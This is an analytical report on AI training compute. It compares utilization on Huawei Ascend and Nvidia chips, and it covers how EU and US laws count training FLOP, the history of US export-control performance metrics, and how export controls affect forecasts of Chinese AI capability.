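The agent's best idea was to process several tokens together, because neighboring tokens select almost identical entries and the original code fetched those entries again for each token. This made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

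The team merged many of the small operations into larger ones. The table shows the time per step for three parts of the model before and after this change. Hyper-connections are parallel copies of a layer's running result that the model mixes using learned weights. SwiGLU is the function that experts apply between matrix multiplications, and rotary encoding gives attention each token's position in the text.

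| Part of the model | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections | 4.91 | 2.07 | 2.4 |
| SwiGLU | 2.29 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| Rotary encoding | 3.02 | 1.06 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.22 | 3.54 | 2.9 |

The hyper-connections were delayed partly because one line of Python converted 16-bit numbers to 32 bits too early, which doubled the memory traffic of everything after it. Removing the early conversion cut the time spent on format changes there from about 410 to 14 milliseconds per step.

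#### How much each kind of change contributed

These measurements suggest that the rewritten operations saved roughly 8 seconds per step, about 6.7 from the combined operations and 1.4 from faster sparse attention. The 52.2% share implies that operations initially took about 78 seconds per step in total. That total had to fall to the equivalent of about 27 seconds for MFU to reach 34.22%.

If the team had made only these rewrites, MFU would have risen from 11.67% to about 13%. If it had made them last, they would have raised MFU from about 26% to 34.22%. The rewrites therefore account for roughly 1 to 8 of the 22.5 points gained, depending on the order. Most of the gain came from dividing the work differently and from the memory this freed. The estimate assumes that operation time rises and falls with step length, which is only approximately true when operations overlap.

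The final utilization of 34.22% corresponds to about 257 TFLOP/s per 910C, or two thirds of the 385 that DeepSeek got from each H800 with a different model. All of the improvement came from software, so nobody could have predicted the cluster's effective compute from its specifications alone. A forecaster who assumed the usual 35–40% utilization for the starting system would have overestimated its effective compute by a factor of three.

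### Pre-training on Ascend

In April 2025, Huawei published results for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion weights that it pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six FLOP per weight per token, the run used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, nearly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

In May 2025, Huawei reported an MFU of 30% for training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Later that month it reported 41% on a cluster of about 10,000. The larger cluster used servers with the older 910B chip, without CloudMatrix's pod-wide links, so neither result measures what the pods add. Both figures come from Huawei, which sells the hardware.

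A small comparison from outside Huawei puts the same model on both companies' chips. He and colleagues, whose AI agents wrote purpose-built training software, measured MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on two H100s and on two Ascend 910s:

| Chip | MFU with established software | MFU with purpose-built software |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% |

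Purpose-built software closed nearly half the gap. The agents needed only three to five rounds to beat the established software on Ascend, compared with 12 to 20 on the H100, which suggests that Huawei's standard software had more room for improvement. The comparison isn't exact because the H100s processed four sequences at a time and the Ascend chips two.

In a longer run on 32 Ascend devices, an earlier version of the purpose-built software reached 37.0%, compared with 33.6% for Huawei's. The final training loss was nearly identical to the established software's (1.3227 and 1.3226), so the extra speed did not come from faulty arithmetic. But a model of this size needs no tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, so the test is little evidence of how Ascend handles the traffic of a large model.

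### Which chips pre-trained DeepSeek-V4?

Public claims about DeepSeek-V4 are easy to confuse because designing a model to run on Ascend chips, post-training it on them and pre-training it on them are separate achievements.

Tom's Hardware calls V4-Pro the first DeepSeek model "built around Ascend from the outset", which could simply mean that DeepSeek designed it to run well on Huawei's chips. The same article cites press reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run of an earlier model, R2, on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site. According to the reports, the causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running finished models.

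The group that includes Huawei makes a narrower claim, that it completed full-parameter post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to a Shenzhen city government announcement that Tom's Hardware cites from the *South China Morning Post*. The group also includes the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, so this is probably the project that *SLAI T-Rex* describes. Tom's Hardware is skeptical of the announcement, partly because it gave no efficiency figure, which would be 34.22% if the two projects are the same.

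If DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Pro on Ascend, Huawei would have had a much bigger success to advertise than post-training. *SLAI T-Rex*, too, presents its work as one of the first full-stack efforts to train a trillion-weight mixture of experts on non-GPU hardware. The starting MFU of 11.67% also suggests that the public Ascend software for V4 did not come from a large, well-tuned training run.

Pre-training on Nvidia chips seems more likely on this evidence, but it is not established. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code for the H800 and could have done the same for Ascend without publishing it. Companies may also have reasons not to reveal which chips they use.

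### From a thousand chips to a frontier run

The post-training result is a reasonable guide to how fast 910Cs can run a single training step of V4-Pro at that scale, because pre-training would use the same model and much of the same code. But the result is weak evidence that a developer could pre-train such a model on Ascend.

According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, pre-training would take at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two and a half times DeepSeek-V3's effective compute. A thousand 910Cs at 34.22% MFU would need about 14 months to do this.

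To finish in three months, a developer would need about 4,600 chips, or 12 CloudMatrix pods. Some traffic, such as data-parallel communication, would then have to cross a slower network between pods, which would probably lower MFU somewhat. Training on the announcement's 1,000 chips would take longer still if those chips were single dies.

Reliability is harder to judge from a short run. *SLAI T-Rex* reports a stability test in which the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash was fine-tuned for 800 steps on 128 dies, with no skipped steps or numerical failures. The run covered about 840 million tokens, and V4-Pro's pre-training used about 38,000 times as many. A cluster of thousands of Ascend chips would also have to recover from frequent failures without losing much time, as Meta's Llama 3 cluster did. The reported trouble with R2 was partly due to instability, which MFU does not measure.

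Fine-tuning also tolerates numerical errors better than pre-training, because it starts from a model that already works and changes the weights very little at each step. Pre-training starts from random weights and makes much larger changes. A rewritten operation that rounds slightly differently could pass an 800-step test and still cause problems over months of pre-training.

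## Which count of compute do laws and forecasts use?

Laws and forecasts count compute in three ways, and the same training run can fall above or below a legal threshold depending on which one is used. BIS adds up the peak arithmetic of installed chips. The European Union counts the operations that went into a model, which a developer may either calculate from the model's architecture or estimate from chips, time and utilization. Forecasters use all three methods.

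| Count | How to calculate it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic of installed chips | Sum of the chips' TPP | Speed, with no running time |
| Hardware estimate | Chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization | Operations performed |
| Architecture count | FLOP per token × tokens | Operations performed |

Outsiders rarely know a run's MFU, so for the hardware estimate they assume a utilization.

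### Counting installed chips

The limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies is in aggregate TPP, a measure of speed. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) states that the aim is to keep these companies from reaching the level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. But how much training a customer can do also depends on how long it rents the chips. At DeepSeek's MFU of 39%, a customer just under the limit of 12 million TPP could perform about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, two and a half times the effective compute of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, and could continue for a second year.

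Forecasters use a similar unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses it in *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* to add up chips from different makers, with a range for each estimate. The institute estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of it. Analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak arithmetic speed. On that basis, an H800 and an H200 each count as one H100, and an H20 counts as 0.15.

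For individual training runs, the institute estimates operations instead, from the architecture or from chip time, depending on what the developer has published.

### The European Union's formulas

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. In guidelines published that July, the European Commission (2025) sets out how to count. The hardware formula is

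C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s per chip and U the average utilization. The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, the guidelines accept the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the total number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Developers may use any method, provided that they document their assumptions and believe the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Near the threshold that is a wide margin, since an honest report of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could describe a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵.

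The EU's threshold counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who runs an H100 at peak speed in FP8 instead of BF16 therefore moves toward the threshold twice as fast, although the chip's TPP is the same in both formats.

#### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model, not only to its pre-training. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer throws away. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. Developers may leave out:

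- recalculating intermediate results to save memory
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- failed experiments whose results they discard
- training reward models, which score a model's answers
- training a larger model whose outputs then teach a smaller one
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible

The first exclusion matches the definition of effective compute used here. Because of the others, two companies with the same chips, kept equally busy, can report very different totals.

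#### Which utilization?

The guidelines define U only as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", and two worked examples assume 50%. If U means the percentage that monitoring tools display, it could be close to 100% on a cluster with a low MFU. The formula gives the same result as the architecture count only if U is the MFU, measured against the same peak as H.

Assuming a standard MFU is even riskier for reinforcement learning. In the earlier estimate, an H100 that spends 90% of its time generating rollouts has an MFU of about 7% over the whole run, so a developer who assumed 50% would overstate the compute about sevenfold. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, but the rule on discarded samples suggests that failed attempts count too.

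### American thresholds of 10²⁶

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Neither law gives a formula like the EU's. Both refer to operations, which suggests that the threshold applies to work performed rather than the chips' peak capacity, but whether to count cases such as recalculated results is open to argument.

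BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, controlling exports of the weights of models trained with at least that many, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The same rule measured chips by TPP. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

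### Twelve million TPP on different chips

The H100, H800 and H200 have the same TPP, so 758 of any one of them stay just under the 12 million limit. The table compares what a customer gets. The H20 is below the thresholds of entry 3A090, so its row only illustrates how the unit works.

| Chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Peak BF16 (PFLOP/s) | Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Total NVLink, both directions (TB/s) |
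|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 750 | 2,539 | 682 |
| H800 | 758 | 750 | 2,539 | 303 |
| H200 | 758 | 750 | 3,638 | 682 |
| H20 | 5,067 | 750 | 20,268 | 4,560 |

A PFLOP/s is a thousand TFLOP/s. The peak is the same in every row, but compared with the H100s, the H200s have 43% more memory bandwidth and the H800s have 56% less NVLink bandwidth.

How much this matters depends on the workload. On the GPT-3-sized layer from the earlier example, 758 H100s achieve about 386 PFLOP/s and 758 H800s about 327, which is 15% less. When a 70-billion-weight model generates text one conversation at a time, the upper bound is about 36,000 tokens per second for the H100s and 290,000 for the H20s, an eightfold difference at equal TPP.

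### DeepSeek-V3 on both sides of 10²⁵

By the earlier calculation, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of nominal compute at the BF16 peak. At the FP8 peak, the nominal figure doubles to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table adds figures that a developer or an outsider could get by applying the EU's formulas in different ways.

| Method | FLOP | Side of 10²⁵ |
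|---|---|---|
| Six per active weight per token | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Operations counted from the architecture | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Chip time × BF16 peak × 50% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Chip time × FP8 peak × 50% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Just below |
| Chip time × BF16 peak | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Just below |
| Chip time × FP8 peak | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Six per weight per token, counting all weights | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Above |

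The architecture count is the best figure for the EU's purposes, and it puts DeepSeek's pre-training well below the threshold. The approximation with active weights and the estimate that assumes 50% of peak BF16 throughput both fall within the 30% margin. The estimate that assumes 50% of peak FP8 throughput does not, because DeepSeek reached only about 19.5% of that peak.

The last row applies the dense-model formula to a mixture-of-experts model. P counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights, but each token uses only 37 billion, so the formula gives 16 times the true count. The guidelines restrict the formula to dense models, but someone who overlooked that condition could place the run far above the threshold.

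Reflection AI's Beam is an even clearer example of how assuming a utilization can give the wrong estimate. Its 6,144 chips could nominally perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ BF16 FLOP in 21.9 days. Assuming 50% utilization gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but calculating from the tokens and active weights gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Beam's run had nearly three times the nominal compute of DeepSeek-V3's but performed slightly fewer operations.

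### How the United States rated computers before AI chips

US officials needed a measure of computing power long before AI chips existed, because they restricted exports of supercomputers. From 1991 to 2006 they used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Like any peak rate, CTP did not show how well a machine would run a given application. A higher MTOPS figure indicated only greater raw performance, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). In 2000, exporters needed a license to sell countries of concern a computer above 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found that buyers could join uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was "outdated and invalid". Thresholds also went out of date quickly, and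 in January 2002 the president raised the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to review the system, and a panel from government and industry then worked on a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for multimedia, and so overstated those processors' scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. As a result, it rated commodity machines too close to the specialized supercomputers that mattered most for national security. CTP had also become hard to calculate, sometimes requiring secret design details.

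#### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed the new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), in 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, adopted it, and BIS put it into effect in April 2006:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which have instructions for calculating on long lists of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted TFLOP/s, and the main licensing threshold was 0.75.

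The weights are, in effect, utilization rates set by law. BIS based them on the share of peak performance that the two kinds of machine reached on real applications. Each weight applied to a whole class of processors, so a developer could not change a machine's rating by tuning its software.

APP also crudely accounted for the links between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) instructs exporters to add up all the processors in a machine with a proprietary high-speed network. A cluster on a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, has only the APP of its fastest server.

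In the guide's examples, a 2.6 GHz AMD processor rates 0.00156. A cluster of four-processor servers connected by Ethernet rates 0.00624, the same as a single server, however many servers it has. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed rates about 1.6, more than twice the licensing threshold. Under this convention, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have counted as a single server of eight chips, because InfiniBand connects the servers.

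By contrast, BIS counts linked data centers together under its 2026 limit on rented computing. The definition of a link, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes it, sets no minimum speed and does not distinguish standard networks from proprietary ones.

APP would not work as a limit on AI chips, because a chip that could not calculate with 64-bit numbers would have an APP of zero, however fast its BF16 arithmetic. In 2006, BIS stopped counting operations on shorter numbers to avoid inflating the figures. AI training uses those operations most, and TPP counts them again. BIS kept APP for high-performance computers and was still adjusting its limits in 2016 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*).

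#### Why the formula left out bandwidth

Officials had considered formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth but rejected them because of problems with definitions and because exporters would have had to disclose even more proprietary data than CTP required.

A simple formula illustrates the problem with definitions. Suppose a chip first reads its data and then calculates, without overlap:

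combined rate = 1 ÷ (1/peak + b/memory bandwidth)

Here b is the number of bytes the work needs per operation. For work that does 1,000 FLOP per byte (b = 0.001), roughly like pre-training, the H100's rating is 764 TFLOP/s and the H20's is 143. For work that does 1 FLOP per byte (b = 1), like generating text for one user, the H100's rating is 3.3 TFLOP/s and the H20's is 3.9. Because the ranking depends on b, a regulator would have to choose b before ranking the chips.

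### Arguments for and against counting peak arithmetic

Under the 2006 guide, an export rating should be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit and expressible as a single number. Peak arithmetic rate meets all four requirements. An exporter can usually calculate it from published specifications before the sale, without running a benchmark or knowing which model the buyer will train.

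A limit on peak rate is stable because software tuning cannot raise the peak, whereas it can raise effective compute. The guide notes that tuning could double an application's performance in some cases, and the *SLAI T-Rex* team nearly tripled its MFU on Ascend chips. If a rule limited effective compute, the same cluster could be legal when a company bought it and illegal after a few months of software work.

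The main objection is that the ceiling is much looser for some chips and tasks than for others. The H200 uses the same logic die as the H100, and the Institute for Progress calls it essentially a memory-heavy version of that chip, with six stacks of more advanced high-bandwidth memory instead of five. The H200 is better at running models, but it has the same TPP because TPP does not count memory. This also let Nvidia give the H20 faster memory than the H100.

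Adding up TPP for each customer deals with the clustering that undermined CTP, but it is less simple because a specification sheet does not show who will rent a chip. According to the National Law Review, BIS therefore expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. If a data center won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

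The laboratory tests that BIS requires under its January 2026 rule cover memory bandwidth as well as TPP, so ease of checking is not a reason to count arithmetic alone. The rule sets separate limits for the two, which avoids the need to choose b but gives up the single number that the 2006 guide called for.

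## Do export controls change how compute translates into capability?

Export controls change how much capability a developer gets from its compute, because developers respond to them with different software, models and chips. Forecasters therefore can't apply a relation between compute and capability from unrestricted developers to restricted ones. For limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth, the resulting error equals only a few weeks of growth in frontier training compute. Differences in model design and in the number of chips a developer can get can equal a year or more of that growth.

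### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem fifty years ago, when governments used statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of proposed policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such simulations could not, even in principle, show what a new policy would do. The models' equations summarize the decisions of households and companies, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. When policy changes, people decide differently and the equations stop holding.

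One of Lucas's examples was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. He thought this was a fallacy. Once workers and companies expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and it no longer raises employment.

Lucas also pointed out that a model can forecast well and still be useless for judging a new policy. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations to fit recent errors, which improved the next forecast but gave them no information about what would happen under different rules. He added in a footnote that estimated relations also drift for other reasons, such as changes in technology.

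Before the October 2022 export controls, Nvidia gave its faster chips faster links and memory as well, so a chip's peak arithmetic speed was a fair guide to its other attributes. Nvidia then designed the H800, and later the H20, around the limits in force at the time, and peak arithmetic speed became a poor guide to what a chip could do.

### A small model

Two formulas are enough to show where a rule acts:

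effective compute = u × nominal compute

capability = f(a × effective compute)

Here u is the utilization, or MFU, which depends on bandwidth, software and workload. The factor a is how much each effective FLOP contributes to the model's capability, which depends on the architecture, training data and training methods. The function f is increasing, and its exact shape doesn't matter here.

| What the rule limits | Direct effect | Likely responses |
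|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Lowers u in pre-training | Hide or reduce communication (raises u); change the model to send less data (may lower a) |
| Arithmetic per chip | Lowers nominal compute per chip | Buy more chips; choose models that need less arithmetic (raises a) |
| Memory bandwidth | Lowers u when the model generates text | Shrink the attention cache (raises u) |
| Total chips a customer can use | Lowers nominal compute | Train for longer; choose models that need less arithmetic (raises a) |

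A limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth lowers *u* but leaves nominal compute unchanged. The developer's response can also change *a*. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on four servers, which reduced communication but may have reduced quality somewhat.

Some of the quantities behind u are the same under any rule, such as the bytes a layer sends, the arithmetic it needs and the speed of the link, but developers can change how they arrange the work. To predict the effect of a new limit, a forecaster should therefore work out the best arrangement under that limit rather than reuse the average MFU from past training runs.

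### Why utilization can fall and then recover

When a bandwidth limit first takes effect, u falls because developers' software still suits the old chips. It recovers as they rewrite the software. The table below shows this for the earlier GPT-3-sized example, with 96 chips for each copy of the model. The first two rows repeat earlier results. The third assumes that engineers have learned to overlap half of the tensor-parallel communication with computation on both chips, which makes groups of eight best again on the H800.

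| Stage | H100 MFU | H800 MFU | Extra time on the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same software and groups of eight on both chips | 46% | 39% | 18% |
| H800 users switch to groups of four | 46% | 42% | 11% |
| Half the communication overlaps on both chips | 50% | 45% | 10% |

By the last row, the H800 has almost reached the 46% MFU that the H100 started with. The better software helps the H100 too, so the H800 still takes 10% longer. The effect of the rule is this gap between the two chips at the same date, which a comparison of one developer's MFU before and after the rule could miss.

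Recovering performance lost to slower interconnect also takes time. When the government stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023, BIS judged slower chips "nearly comparable" for training. DeepSeek did not describe its adaptations until it published its account of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It also had to reserve some of each chip's processor cores to hide communication delays, which left fewer for computation.

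### Why counts of FLOP lose comparability

Even a perfect count of effective compute would mislead if restricted and unrestricted developers build different kinds of models. Zhao and colleagues calculate the training cost per token for four models at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Type | Total weights (billions) | GFLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | Mixture of experts | 236 | 155 |
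| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 671 | 250 |
| Qwen 72B | Dense | 72 | 394 |
| Llama 405B | Dense | 405 | 2,448 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the dense 405-billion-weight model on the same tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At six FLOP per weight per token, a dense model trained on those tokens with DeepSeek-V3's compute would have only about 42 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues claim that mixture-of-experts models match or beat dense models that need about ten times as much arithmetic. If so, a forecaster who relied on dense models would greatly underestimate DeepSeek-V3's capability. However, the claim comes from DeepSeek, and a per-token comparison doesn't account for differences in the training data.

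A shortage of arithmetic capacity gives a developer a clear reason to choose a mixture of experts, but slow links do not, because tokens have to travel to their experts in every layer. The switch away from dense models is therefore more likely to be a response to having few chips than to having slow links between them. Developers not subject to export controls also make the switch, as Reflection AI did with Beam.

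A developer can also gain capability from another company's compute by training on text that the company's stronger model has written, a method often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. That would be less than 1% of the tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, so it would add very little to a FLOP count.

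### How much the errors are worth

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. A difference in compute can therefore be converted into the time the frontier takes to grow by the same factor:

months of growth = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln 5

The table applies this to several differences. The last three rows use IFP's October 2025 forecasts of how much more AI computing power the United States would acquire than China in 2026.

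| Difference | Ratio | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| H800 slower than H100, same software | 1.18 | 1.2 (about five weeks) |
| H800 slower than H100, better software on both | 1.10 | 0.7 (about three weeks) |
| Software gain on Ascend chips | 2.93 | 8.0 |
| H100 faster than H20 in pre-training | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| FLOP per token, dense 405B model compared with DeepSeek-V3 | 9.8 | 17.0 |
| US advantage if Nvidia may sell the B30A to China | 4 | 10.3 |
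| US advantage with exports banned but some smuggling | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| US advantage with no exports or smuggling | 31 | 25.6 |

The loss from the H800's slower links is the smallest effect in the table, apart from the same loss after tuning. The Ascend software gain is more than six times as large, and the effect of having fewer chips can be larger still. IFP's smuggling scenario assumes that China obtains 4% of the chips US companies plan to make. That alone cuts the American advantage from 31-fold to about 12-fold, a change equivalent to about seven months. By this measure, small changes in enforcement matter nearly as much as tripling the efficiency of an Ascend cluster, and much more than the bandwidth limits did.

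These time estimates get longer if the frontier grows more slowly, but their order stays the same. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the frontier's growth at 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the 18% slowdown is equivalent to six weeks of growth and the 2.93-fold gain to nine months. At 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in sales of new AI computing capacity, they would be equivalent to about nine weeks and 14 months.

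A constant percentage loss causes a one-time delay. A developer that is always 18% slower stays five weeks behind as long as its nominal compute grows as fast as the frontier's. A developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the frontier's grows fivefold falls another 5.2 months behind every year. Limits on chip supply can therefore have a cumulative effect, unlike a fixed cut in bandwidth.

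### Does software make the controls futile?

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues argue that limits on hardware are futile because better software makes weaker chips good enough. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent appears to have trained on H20s. They expect a repeating cycle in which chip makers sell products just below each threshold, Chinese companies use them effectively and the government lowers the threshold. They propose that the government instead train its own models on constrained hardware to learn what a restricted developer could achieve.

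They are right about the cycle, as the A800, H800 and H20 show. But we can't conclude from a good model trained on H20s that the controls had no effect without knowing what Tencent could have trained on H100s. In pre-training, each H20 does about a sixth of an H100's work, so Tencent would have needed about six times as many H20s as H100s for the same run.

The techniques Gupta and colleagues list, such as mixtures of experts, BF16 training and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, are also available to American companies. In the model above, anything that raises a or u by the same factor for both sides does not change the ratio between them. Epoch AI likewise notes that if a developer has a tenth of a competitor's compute and both benefit equally from a new method, the gap remains tenfold.

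Some of the evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* suggests that the limits on chip supply are leaky, which is a separate problem from software making them irrelevant. The code repository for an image model that Tencent released in May 2024 names A100s, and a later paper on generating video games, apparently from a team with ties to Tencent, reports experiments on eight H100s. Companies may have bought the A100s before the controls or obtained restricted chips through third parties.

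#### Can a developer with less compute catch up?

To catch up, a developer with less compute needs gains that help it more than they help its competitor. Epoch AI considers three sources of such gains: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the output of their models.

Developers with fewer chips probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods. Scarcity encourages efficiency, and a small developer has less to lose from a risky experiment. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some methods, such as the Transformer architecture, bring larger gains at larger scale. Copying saves research costs, but companies with more compute can copy too, especially when DeepSeek and others publish their methods. A developer that copies a method also has to train a new model, which may take another three months.

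Distillation favors the developer that is behind, because the method requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Smaller models also absorb less of what the larger one can do. When DeepSeek trained other models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and one with 7 billion weights scored 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

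### Does the quantity of chips still decide?

McGuire argues that the number and quality of chips matter more than the efficiency gains. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, their total computing power would be only about 5% of Nvidia's that year. He expects the share to fall to 2% by 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips. Because he compares peak arithmetic, he in effect assumes that both companies' chips have the same u.

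Allowing for software doesn't reverse the conclusion. If every Ascend cluster gained the full 2.93-fold and Nvidia's customers gained nothing, Nvidia's advantage in 2025 would still be about sevenfold, or about 14 months of growth. The American advantage is large even for single sites. McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2025 is 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates the largest known AI data center at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about five times the combined peak performance of those chips.

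But Huawei's output understates the compute available in China, because Chinese companies also import and rent chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. Nvidia delivered five times as many chips, but if they were all H20s, they had only about twice the peak arithmetic of Huawei's output, because a 910B has 2.5 times the peak of an H20. Blablová and Rahman also found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. They conclude that weaker domestic chips make large training runs more expensive but not impossible.

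National totals are also a poor guide to whether one developer can train one model. By the earlier estimate, pre-training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three months would take about 4,600 Ascend 910Cs, or just over 1% of McGuire's median estimate for one year's production. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to limit the largest training runs, the number of experiments and the number of users than to prevent a run of this size. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

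IFP adds that the comparison should be between clusters rather than individual chips. Nvidia's proposed B30A would have had half the performance of its B300 at about half the price, so a Chinese developer could have bought twice as many. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. With a fixed budget, that difference equals about six weeks of growth in training compute, close to the H800's penalty. A limit on per-chip performance does little if the developer can buy more chips at the same price per FLOP.

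#### What the capability gap shows

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in training compute. The difference in companies' total spending on compute can be much larger. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

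The comparison is rough because total spending also covers experiments and serving users, and because these two companies aren't China's largest. But it is consistent with efficiency and distillation making up only part of the shortfall. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap may be widening.

More recent evidence is mixed. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot released in July 2026 as a rival to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open model was Chinese. A model can match the frontier on some benchmarks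 and still be months behind on others.

### Are the published successes typical?

Most evidence about adaptation comes from developers who succeeded. DeepSeek published detailed figures for a run that went well on H800s, but its reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is known only through the press. Blablová and Rahman describe the utilization of large Huawei clusters as historically poor. A forecaster who treated the best published MFU as typical would therefore overestimate what most restricted developers achieve. If an Ascend cluster ran at 11.67%, assuming 34% would put the forecast off by eight months.

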